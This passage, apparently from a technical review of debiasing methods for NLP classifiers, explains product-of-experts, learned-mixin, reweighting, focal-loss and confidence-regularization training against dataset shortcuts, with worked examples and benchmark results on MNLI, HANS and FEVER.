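Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with a short argument. Write s for the shortcut feature of an example, r for everything else about it, and c for the label. Assume that s and r are independent once the label is given. Then

p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) · p(s | c, r), by Bayes' rule,

= p(c | r) · p(s | c), by the independence assumption,

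∝ p(c | r) · p(c | s) / p(c), by Bayes' rule again.

Ordinary training approximates the left side, the probability of a label given the whole example. The bias-only model approximates p(c | s). If training makes the product of the two models match the left side, the main model must provide the remaining factor, p(c | r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. This method doesn't require an input that contains r without s, which developers usually can't build. Clark and colleagues drop p(c) because the three labels are equally common in MNLI, so dividing by it has no effect.

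The independence assumption is strong. It requires that, among pairs with the same label, the shortcut feature gives no information about the rest of the pair. This is plausible for a stray token added to the text, but less so for words that carry meaning. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the premise "I love dogs" with two hypotheses: "I don't love dogs", which contradicts it, and "I don't love cats", which is neutral. The negation alone doesn't determine the label, but no one could determine the label without it, so p(c | r) is not quite the prediction a developer wants. The main model still receives the negation as input and can learn to use it properly, but the derivation no longer guarantees that it will.

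### What the product does to pairs A and B

Training on the product raises the score of an example's correct label y by 1 − q(y), where q is the combined probability, instead of the 1 − p(y) of plain cross-entropy. It lowers each wrong label's score by that label's combined probability.

Pairs A and B both have full word overlap, but A is an entailment and B is neutral because the doctor and the lawyer swap roles. A bias-only model that uses word overlap gives both pairs a probability of 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other two labels. The table shows how strongly training pushes the main model towards the correct label in each of three states.

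| State of the main model | Pair | Push, plain cross-entropy | Push, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (one third on each label) | A | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | B | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Relies on overlap (0.90 on entailment) | A | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Relies on overlap | B | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Correct (0.90 on the right label) | A | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Correct | B | 0.10 | 0.51 |

When the main model gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction is the same as the bias-only model's. That prediction is nearly right for pair A and badly wrong for pair B, so B pushes almost ten times as hard. Once the main model gives the right label 0.90 on both pairs, the combined probability of the right label for pair A is 0.81 / 0.815, or 0.994. For pair B, the main model gives neutral 0.90 and the bias-only model gives it 0.05, while for entailment these values are swapped. The two labels therefore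 tie at 0.49 each, and the push is still 0.51. The main model would have to give neutral almost 0.99 for its combined probability to reach 0.90.

He and colleagues analysed the two extremes. Apart from a constant, the quantity that training maximises on each example is

log p(y) − log Σ b(k) · p(k),

where the sum runs over the labels k. The first term is the ordinary objective. The second penalises the main model for putting its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model. The gradient of the whole expression is

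∇ log p(y) − Σ q(k) · ∇ log p(k).

If the bias-only model is certain and right, b(y) and q(y) are both 1, whatever the main model predicts. The two gradient terms cancel, so the example does not update the main model. If the bias-only model's prediction is uniform, q equals p. The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to one, so the example keeps its ordinary gradient.

Training with the product also means that learning the shortcut no longer lowers the loss. Over eight pairs like A and one like B, roughly MNLI's ratio, learning the shortcut cuts the average plain cross-entropy from 1.10 to 0.43. With the product, the average loss is already 0.43 when the main model is undecided, because the bias-only model supplies the shortcut's predictions. If the main model learns the shortcut too, the loss rises to 0.65, because the combined model becomes overconfident on pair B. A main model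 that gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on both pairs lowers the loss to 0.09.

The eight pairs like A push the link between overlap and entailment up by a total of 0.80, and pair B pushes it down by 0.90, leaving a net push of only 0.10, compared with 5 under plain training. A similar near-cancellation weakened adversarial training, but here it is useful because the pushes nearly cancel for overlap, which all nine pairs share, but not for word order, which differs between A and B.

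### The injected-label experiment

He and colleagues tested the method with a shortcut of known strength by adding a label and the word "and" to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "entailment and". In the training data, the added label was the true one for a chosen share of the examples and random for the rest. In the test data, it was always random. The bias-only model was a BERT that read the whole hypothesis, to imitate a developer who suspects that the hypothesis leaks the label but doesn't know how.

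The three main models were BERT and two older networks: ESIM, which uses LSTMs, and Decomposable Attention, which matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. With plain training, a mild shortcut did little harm to any of them, but accuracy dropped steeply once the injected word was the true label in more than 60% of the examples. At 90%, accuracy was about 20% lower than without the injected words. With product of experts, accuracy never dropped by more than about 5%, but it started slightly lower because a hypothesis-only BERT also picks up legitimate information, and the main model then gets less training signal to learn it.

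Ideally, the bias-only model would predict the correct label with certainty on every example prefixed with its true label, and give all labels equal probability on the others. By the gradient analysis, product training would then be equivalent to deleting the first group and training normally on the second. No real model could separate the groups from the prefix alone, since a random label looks just like a true one, but the experimenters know which examples belong to the first group and can delete them. Main models trained this way performed best. Their accuracy still fell when the shortcut was very common, simply because few examples remained.

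When the injected word gives the true label in every training example, the method fails. The bias-only model always assigns probability 1 to the correct label, so every gradient is zero and the main model can only guess at test time. Plain training does no better, because in no training example do the injected word and the meaning of the sentences indicate different labels. The product of experts can only amplify exceptions that the training set already contains. He et al. conclude that the developer needs new information in this case, such as additional data.

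### BERT on HANS

For the real shortcuts in MNLI, He and colleagues compared three bias-only models. The first was a BERT given only the hypothesis. The second added up the word vectors of each sentence, which discards word order (a "bag of words"). The third used handcrafted features, including the words the sentences share, how much they overlap, negation and the difference in length. The models scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4% respectively on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%.

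The table shows results with BERT as the main model. The HANS results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of pairs labeled non-entailed that really are) with recall (the share of non-entailed pairs that the model finds). The handcrafted bias-only model scored 66.7 on entailed pairs and zero on non-entailed ones, the same as a model that answers "entailment" for every pair.

| Training | MNLI accuracy | Entailed F1, mean | Non-entailed F1, lexical overlap | Non-entailed F1, subsequence | Non-entailed F1, constituent |
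|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.5 | 67.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Product, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 75.5 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Product, bag of words | 82.1 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Product, handcrafted | 81.7 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Deletion, handcrafted | 51.7 | 7.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

With the handcrafted features, the product raised the scores on non-entailed pairs to 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0, but lowered the MNLI score by 2.8 points. Scores on entailed pairs also rose, because the model no longer predicted entailment for nearly every pair.

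In the last row, the developer deletes every training example that the handcrafted bias-only model gets right, and accuracy on MNLI falls to 51.7%. The non-entailed scores look good, but a model that always answers "non-entailed" gets about 66.7. The shortcut gives the wrong label on all the remaining examples, so overlap has become a sign of non-entailment, and the main model has learned the shortcut in reverse. Deletion was the best option in the injected-label experiment because it removed only examples with an artificial cue. On real data, the bias-only model is right about two thirds of the time, so deletion also removes most of the ordinary examples. With the product, those examples still produce small updates to the main model.

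He and colleagues argue that the handcrafted model worked best because it was designed to capture word overlap. Its average over the three subsets supports this, at 57.7 against about 48 for each of the other two. But the highest score on the lexical overlap subset, 79.8, came from the hypothesis-only model, which cannot detect overlap, so something other than removing the overlap shortcut must have contributed. Longer training may have helped. The product converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight passes through the data, compared with four for the plain version, and He later showed that accuracy on HANS keeps rising after accuracy on MNLI has levelled off. Chance may also have played a part, since results on the lexical overlap subset vary widely between plain BERT models. McCoy and colleagues measured 16% accuracy on its non-entailed pairs, and Clark and colleagues measured 49%.

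The main model must also be able to learn something beyond the shortcut. On SNLI, with the bag of words as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 84.7%, but Decomposable Attention's fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so once the bias-only model accounted for what individual words can predict, little was left for it to learn.

Gains were smaller on another set of tests, which append negations that don't affect the label, such as "and false is not true", to MNLI examples. Plain BERT's F1 for entailment was 2.4, and the best product model's was 17.9. He et al. note that such odd phrases may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

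### When the bias-only model is unreliable

The independence assumption can fail in a way that harms the main model. To show this, Clark and colleagues built three artificial versions of MNLI with a token added to the start of each hypothesis. The bias-only model received only this token, and the main model was a recurrent network that predates BERT.

- **Indicator.** The token names the correct label 80% of the time.
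- **Excluder.** The token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
- **Dependent.** In 80% of examples, the token names the correct label with a probability of 90%, and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1".

Each cell of the table gives accuracy in percent, first with random tokens at test time and then with tokens as informative as in training. A model that ignores the token gets the same score in both cases. The reweighting baseline multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. It has no combined prediction.

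| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Plain, on data with random tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

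On Indicator, every method works. On Excluder, reweighting achieves little, because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so almost all the weights are the same. The product of experts acts on each label separately. The bias-only model gives the named label a probability of only 0.03, so when the main model gives the three labels equal probability, the gradient against the named label is 0.03, compared with 0.33 in plain training. Training therefore does little to teach the main model the exclusion rule.

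The product is poorly suited to Dependent because the bias-only model receives only the first token. That token indicates the correct label about 79% of the time overall, so the bias-only model always gives the indicated label a probability of about 0.79. But the main model also receives the last token, and a "1" there means the first token is random. For the combined prediction to be one third for each label in these examples, a main model with no other information would have to give the indicated label only 0.06. The trained main model leaned this way, giving the indicated label an average of 22.5% on examples ending in "1", when the unbiased figure is about 33%. This over-compensation corrects the bias-only model's mistake during training but introduces an error at test time, when the main model is used alone.

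### The learned mixin and its entropy penalty

Clark and colleagues' answer is to let training decide, for each example, how much the bias-only model should count. In their "learned mixin", the combined prediction becomes

q = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b), with g(x) = softplus(w · h),

where h is the main model's last hidden layer for the example x, and w is a vector that training adjusts along with the other weights. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is always positive, so g can't turn the bias-only model's prediction upside down. With g = 1, the formula is the ordinary product. With g = 0, the bias-only model has no influence.

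On Dependent, g worked as intended. It was 0.00 on examples where the token was random and averaged 1.91 on the others. The main model no longer had anything to compensate for, and when the token was random, it assigned the label named by the token an average probability of 34.5%.

The extra freedom also gives the main model a way out. It can learn the shortcut itself and set g close to zero everywhere, which amounts to plain training. This happened on several real datasets. To prevent it, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

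R = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the labels, and w is now a constant that the developer chooses. If g is zero, the distribution inside H is uniform and the penalty is at its largest. Training therefore keeps g high enough for the bias-only model to make a definite prediction.

They tested all versions on four further tests outside NLI. VQA-CP consists of questions about images, and its most common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What sport…" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" at test time. Adversarial SQuAD consists of questions to be answered from a passage, which contains an added misleading sentence that resembles the question. TriviaQA-CP, which they built themselves, excludes either all questions about places or all questions about people from training and then uses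 them for testing. The bias-only models used the question type, the word match between the question and each sentence, and named-entity tags. Each test has its own accuracy measure, in percent.

| Test | Plain | Reweighting | Product | Learned mixin | With entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
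| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 44.4 |

On Adversarial SQuAD, the learned mixin's g averaged only 0.13 without the penalty, and the model scored no better than one with plain training. The penalty raised the average to 5.16 and the score by almost ten points, but accuracy on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9. On VQA-CP, even without the penalty, g correlated with how accurate the bias-only model was likely to be, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

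The results in the last column are much weaker evidence than they appear, because Clark and colleagues chose the constant w on the test sets. They acknowledge this and explain that none of the datasets had a separate development set with a similar shift. The values they chose range from 0.005 to 2.0, so a developer with no examples from the target distribution would have little basis for choosing w. The plain product has no such constant, so its gains are more trustworthy, though smaller.

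### Product and reweighting on HANS

On HANS, the more elaborate methods scored lower than the simplest one. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with a linear bias-only model whose features describe the word overlap between the two sentences. The table gives averages over eight runs, with the three subsets of HANS combined.

| Training | HANS overall | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | MNLI |
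|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.40 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 83.5 |
| Product | 67.92 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
| Learned mixin | 64.00 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 84.3 |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | 66.15 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 84.0 |

The order of the top two methods means little, since the standard deviation between runs was more than 3.5 points for both. The product of experts gained 45 points on non-entailed pairs but lost 34 on entailed ones, so much of the change comes from the model answering "entailment" less readily. On the lexical overlap subset, its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 96% to 54%. The learned mixin still got almost all of the entailed pairs right but corrected few of the non-entailed ones.

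Part of this shift probably comes from how Clark and colleagues trained the bias-only model. They gave entailment and non-entailment equal total weight, and split the non-entailment probability equally between neutral and contradiction. For a pair with uninformative features, this model predicts 0.50 for entailment and 0.25 for each of the other labels, although each label makes up about a third of MNLI. The main model then has to predict 0.20 for entailment and 0.40 for each of the others so that the combined prediction matches those proportions. When the main model is used alone at test time, it therefore tends to give entailment too little probability.

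### The bias-only model's confidence matters

The same kind of error can arise without any reweighting. The effects of eight pairs like A and one like B nearly cancelled out because the bias-only model gave entailment a probability of 0.90, close to its true share of such pairs, eight ninths. If the bias-only model gave entailment 0.98, the eight pairs would strengthen the link between overlap and entailment by 0.16 while pair B would weaken it by 0.98, so the main model would learn to treat overlap as evidence against entailment.

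Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, worked out when this happens. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the examples it labels as entailment with probability 0.90 are entailments. For tasks with two labels, they proved that once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, any further error makes the main model worse at finding the label that the legitimate features support. They also proved that the ideal main model rejects the most likely label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label more than its true probability given the whole example. Suppose the true probability of entailment for a pair is 0.95, and the bias-only model gives 0.98. The main model then has to raise the combined probability of non-entailment from 0.02 to 0.05, so on its own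 it will answer "non-entailment".

Commonly used bias-only models were poorly calibrated, so Xiong and colleagues added a calibration step between the two stages. The simplest version divides the bias-only model's scores by a constant before the softmax, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing its answers. A more flexible version, Dirichlet calibration, applies a learned linear transformation to the log probabilities. With the flexible version and the word-overlap model, BERT's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on MNLI, where plain training gives 84.2%. Of these two gains, only the one on MNLI exceeds the variation between runs. On FEVER-Symmetric, the score rose from 62.0% to 65.9%.

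Calibration does not always recover in-distribution accuracy. The hypothesis-only model for MNLI was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. Calibration also made the learned mixin slightly worse on HANS, perhaps because g already adjusts the bias-only model's confidence.

### Shortcut-consistent examples that still teach something

Even a perfectly calibrated bias-only model effectively shrinks the training set. When it is confident and right about an example, the main model learns almost nothing from that example, although the example may also contain good evidence for its label. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They would prefer a method that makes the main model solve such examples without the shortcut, but suspect that this would require control over how the model reaches each answer.

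Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how often this waste might occur. They took MNLI and FEVER examples that both a plain BERT and a bias-only model classified correctly, deleted one token at a time, and recorded how much each deletion lowered the score of the correct label, which gave a profile of the tokens each model relied on. Two annotators judged whether the two models relied on similar evidence in 1,000 examples, and these judgments set the similarity cutoff for the rest. On MNLI, the models relied on clearly different tokens in 32% of the examples. On FEVER, the share was about a third with one bias-only model and nearly half with another. In one MNLI example, the bias-only model labeled a pair a contradiction mostly because of "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

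These differences were most common among entailed pairs. On contradictions, BERT mostly relied on the same cues as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that using different tokens does not make a model's reasoning sound, because the model may just be following a different shortcut.

Both of them went on to build this comparison into the loss, with Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*. For each training example, they compute how strongly each token influences each model's prediction, by multiplying the token's embedding by the gradient of the predicted label's score. The cosine similarity ρ between the two resulting profiles lies between 0 and 1. The loss is then a mixture,

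ρ* · (product loss) + α · (1 − ρ*) · (plain cross-entropy), with ρ* = ρ raised to the power q(y)^β,

where α and β are constants and q(y) is, as before, the combined probability of the correct label. If the models rely on the same tokens, ρ* is close to 1 and the product loss applies. If they rely on different tokens and agree on the right answer, plain cross-entropy takes over.

Pairs A and B show the effect of the exponent. The figures here assume that the main model is undecided, that α and β are 1, as Modarressi and colleagues set them for MNLI, and that ρ* is treated as fixed during the step. On pair A, q(y) is 0.90. When the similarity ρ is 0.95, the push towards entailment is about 0.13, close to the product's 0.10. When ρ is 0.2, the push is about 0.53, so the main model learns from the example almost normally. On pair B, q(y) is only 0.05, which makes ρ* larger than 0.9 even when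 ρ is 0.2. The push on pair B therefore stays large, at about 0.93, however different the two profiles are.

Modarressi and colleagues compared their loss with the ordinary product-of-experts loss and with a fixed mixture of that loss and cross-entropy. They reran the earlier methods because the published code did not reproduce the published scores. The table gives BERT's average accuracy in percent over six runs. For MNLI, the bias-only model was a very small BERT. This idea comes from *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), which uses a weak model so that researchers do not have to identify the shortcut. For FEVER, the bias-only model for the new loss was a BERT that reads only the claim, while the two earlier methods again used the small BERT.

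| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Product plus cross-entropy, fixed mixture | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| Mixture by token similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

On HANS, the similarity measure did no better than the ordinary product, but it recovered 1.7 of the 3.6 points that the product had lost on MNLI. The larger lead on FEVER-Symmetric is partly due to the better bias-only model. With the claim-only model and a fixed mixture, the score was already 65.2%, and the remaining difference of 1.8 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Because of this variation, evaluating each choice of α and β takes several training runs, which is why Modarressi and colleagues did not try larger models.

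## Reweighting and softened targets: changing how much each example counts, 2019 to 2022

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so that examples consistent with the shortcut count for less. It is simpler than product of experts, which instead changes the prediction used to compute the loss, and on several tests it worked about as well. Its main weakness is that a large network can end up fitting every training example whatever the weights are.

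### One minus the bias-only model's probability

The simplest rule is the reweighting baseline of Clark and colleagues, which weights each example by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

If a bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 on both pair A (labelled entailment) and pair B (labelled neutral), the weights are 0.10 for A and 0.95 for B. The table shows how strongly each kind of training pushes the main model towards the correct label.

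| State of the main model | Pair | Plain | Weighted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (one third on each label) | A | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | B | 0.67 | 0.633 | 0.95 |
| Correct (0.90 on the right label) | A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Correct | B | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.51 |

At the start, pair B affects the main model's updates 9.5 times as strongly as pair A under both methods. Once the main model answers correctly, the product of experts keeps updating it on pair B, whereas under reweighting the updates shrink with the main model's own error. Reweighting therefore doesn't train the main model to over-compensate for the bias-only model's mistakes. But it also stops emphasising pair B as soon as the main model fits it, even if the model has only memorised it.

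For a task with two labels, one minus the probability is a natural weight. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs with some feature are entailments, and that the bias-only model is calibrated, so it gives entailment a probability of 0.80. The 80 entailments then get a weight of 0.20 each and the 20 other pairs get 0.80 each, so each group has a total weight of 16. The feature therefore no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

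### The debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, added an exponent to the rule. Their debiased focal loss on an example is

−(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y),

where p(y) is the main model's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. Setting γ to 0 gives plain cross-entropy, and setting it to 1 gives the simple rule. They used 2 by default, which makes the weights 0.01 for pair A and 0.90 for pair B. The name comes from the focal loss, a 2017 method that lowers the weight of examples a classifier already gets right by itself.

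They also trained the two models together, instead of training the bias-only model first and freezing it. They kept the gradient of the bias-only model's loss from reaching any weights the two models share, because that gradient would train the main model's encoder to use the shortcut.

In the example with 100 pairs, a γ of 2 overcorrects. The 80 entailments now have a total weight of 3.2 and the other 20 pairs have 12.8, so the feature predicts non-entailment 80% of the time. The reversal is milder when the bias-only model is less confident, as it usually is on MNLI. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that a bias-only model with word-overlap features was more than 80% confident on only 12% of the MNLI examples.

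Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the debiased focal loss with product of experts, using BERT as the main model. The bias-only model's input was only the claim for FEVER and only the hypothesis for SNLI and MNLI. For HANS, it used features such as whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each challenge set below the matching in-distribution test set. MNLI-hard is the MNLI counterpart of SNLI-hard.

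| Test | Plain | Debiased focal loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 86.0 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| SNLI | 90.5 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.5 | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| MNLI, genres not in training | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| MNLI-hard, genres not in training | 77.6 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| MNLI, training genres | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| HANS | 61.9 | 69.3 | 66.3 |

Product of experts scored about two points higher than the debiased focal loss on FEVER-Symmetric, but three points lower on HANS. On the two hard sets, the methods were less than a point apart.

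The HANS results by label show no sign of a reversed shortcut. With the debiased focal loss, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 25% to 49%, and its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 90%. Product of experts changed both less, to 37% and 96%. Both models still answered "entailment" too often. Setting the focal loss's γ to 3 raised the HANS score to 72.0% and lowered MNLI accuracy to 82.8%, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose that value by its score on HANS itself. The default γ of 2 did no better than the 69.2% Clark and colleagues had reported for the simple rule.

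The same weighting lowered a weaker main model's accuracy on the full test set much more. InferSent, the LSTM model from the adversarial experiments, gained 4.1 points on SNLI-hard with the debiased focal loss but lost 10.7 on the full SNLI test set. With product of experts, it gained 4.8 and lost 3.9.

Training against one shortcut did not help with another. When the bias-only model read only the hypothesis, BERT scored between 60% and 61% on HANS with either method, slightly below plain training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data. Their result supports the suspicion that longer training produced some of the large gain that He and colleagues saw with a hypothesis-only model.

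A developer can counter both shortcuts at once by training two bias-only models and either averaging their predictions before computing the weights or multiplying both into the product of experts. With the averaged weights, BERT scored 78.4% on MNLI-hard and 69.1% on HANS, close to the best result for each shortcut alone. With the joint product, it scored 78.6% and 68.0%.

Finally, they trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The average gain was 1.0 points for the debiased focal loss and 0.8 for product of experts. There was no gain or a small loss on MNLI, whose cues resemble SNLI's. As in the earlier adversarial experiments, they tuned the method's strength on labeled examples from each target dataset.

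### Weights from word counts

A developer can also compute weights directly from the training data, without a bias-only model. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER, to counter giveaway phrases such as "did not". They gave every training example i the weight 1 + αᵢ, with αᵢ positive, and looked for the values that minimise

Σ over phrases w of [ max over labels c of s(w, c) ] + λ · ‖α‖.

Here s(w, c) is the weighted share of label c among the claims that contain w. The sum is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the three labels. The last term, the length of the vector of all the α values, keeps the weights from growing too large. The solution raises the weight of claims that contain a phrase associated with one label but have a different label.

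The optimisation runs once, before training, and it almost exactly achieved its aim. Among claims containing "did not", the weighted share that were refuted fell from 83% to 35%, and for "yet to" it fell from 90% to 33%. But BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Balancing individual phrases evidently leaves most of the problem in place, perhaps because a network can combine several weak cues. When Utama and colleagues reran the method, it matched product of experts on FEVER-Symmetric, at 61.7%, and lost only 0.3 points on FEVER, while product of experts lost 2.5.

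Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, also started from individual words. They worked mainly on question matching in Chinese, the same task as in Quora Question Pairs. They called a word biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of these have the same label. For example, the Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 training pairs, 33 of which are matches. They computed the example weights in three steps.

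1. Each biased word gets a score, which is the share of its most common label plus a small constant times its frequency.
2. Each example gets the average score of its biased words. If a biased word and the amount of word overlap suggest different labels, only the lowest word score counts.
3. The example's weight is 1 − β · (its score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), where β is a constant. Examples without biased words keep a weight of 1.

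The method scores words but weights whole examples, and an example's weight does not depend on its own label. The word "handy" therefore lowers the weight of its two exceptions as much as that of the 33 pairs that follow the pattern. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the word still predicts a match 94% of the time in the weighted data. The main model learns less from these pairs overall, but unlike the FEVER weights, this method does not correct the imbalance among them.

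The gains were correspondingly small. BERT's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.2% on a challenge set for question matching and from 87.2% to 87.9% on in-distribution data. After training on SNLI, its HANS score rose from 57.7% to 59.3%, and that of the larger RoBERTa from 74.3% to 74.9%. On MNLI, only 993 of the 392,702 training pairs contain a biased word, so the method could change little, and the HANS score rose from 52.0% to 52.2%. Counting words does not detect word overlap, the main shortcut that HANS tests, because overlap is not a property of any single word.

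### Confidence regularization

A drawback of both reweighting and product of experts is that the main model learns little from shortcut-consistent examples. Utama and colleagues found that this largely explained the loss of in-distribution accuracy with product of experts. When they put the bias-only model back into the product at test time, accuracy on MNLI recovered, but the gain on HANS disappeared.

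Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight and changes the label the main model is trained to reproduce. It builds on knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's predicted probabilities.

1. Train a bias-only model and record b(y), its probability for the correct label, on every training example.
2. Train a teacher, a BERT identical to the main model, with plain cross-entropy. Record its probability t(k) for every label k.
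3. Raise each t(k) to the power 1 − b(y), and divide by the sum so that the results add up to one.
4. Train the main model from the start, with these softened probabilities as the target instead of the correct label.

If the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of one, the exponent is zero and every label gets a probability of one third. If it assigns the correct label a probability of zero, the teacher's probabilities don't change.

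Suppose the teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.90 on both pairs and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. For pair A, the exponent is 0.10. Raising the teacher's probabilities to that power gives 0.99 for entailment and 0.74 for each other label, which normalize to targets of 0.40 and 0.30. For pair B, the exponent is 0.95, and the target for neutral is 0.89. The main model still learns from pair A that entailment is the most likely label, but no longer that it is nearly certain.

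Over eight pairs like A and one like B, the average target is 0.36 for entailment, 0.37 for neutral and 0.27 for contradiction. A main model that used only word overlap would minimize its loss by predicting these averages, which give almost no information about the label. To lower the loss further, it has to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

The procedure depends on the teacher having fitted pair B. If the teacher instead follows the shortcut and gives entailment a probability of 0.90, the target for entailment is 0.89, so the main model learns nearly the same mistake.

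With a bias-only model that used word-overlap features, confidence regularization raised BERT's score on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. On FEVER, confidence regularization raised in-distribution accuracy from 85.8% to 86.4% and the FEVER-Symmetric score from 57.9% to 60.5%, though product of experts gained more on FEVER-Symmetric. Product of experts also gained more on MNLI-hard, 3.0 points compared with 1.5.

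As claimed, the method avoids a loss of in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and FEVER, but it does not on paraphrase data. In Quora Question Pairs, the bias-only model solves almost 80% of the training examples, and it is right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of them. Most targets are therefore close to uniform, and the main model learns little from them. The table gives accuracy in percent for paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs on Quora and on its challenge set, PAWS.

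| Training | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularization lost accuracy on both kinds of Quora pair and got only a fifth of the non-paraphrases in PAWS right. Product of experts got half of them right but misclassified many more paraphrases. Confidence regularization was most useful after Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data. It then reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for plain training. Like reweighting, it needs a reasonable supply of examples without the shortcut.

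Part of the gain on HANS is unrelated to the shortcut, because distillation with the teacher's probabilities unchanged raised the score from 61.1% to 64.4%. Weighting each example by the softened probability of its correct label, without distillation, gave 65.3%. The full method gave about 69%.

On MNLI, softened targets reduced the average gap between the main model's confidence and its accuracy from 9.0 to 5.4 points, while product of experts left a gap of 7.7. Softened targets also protect in-distribution accuracy, but calibrating the bias-only model can do the same for product of experts.

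### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not use a bias-only model. The developer divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ, max over groups g, of the average loss of the model with weights θ on group g.

Sagawa and colleagues made this practical for large networks. Their algorithm keeps a weight q for each group. At each step, it multiplies a group's q by exp(ν · the group's current loss), where ν is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight and updates the network.

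Suppose pairs like A form one group and pairs like B another, both starting with a weight q of 0.5. A model that relies on overlap has a loss of 0.11 on the first group and 3.00 on the second. With ν at 0.1, one step raises the second group's weight to 0.57. If the losses stayed the same, ten steps would raise it to 0.95. As the model improves on that group, the group's loss falls and its weight stops growing. The ratio of eight to one does not matter, because the objective uses each group's average loss.

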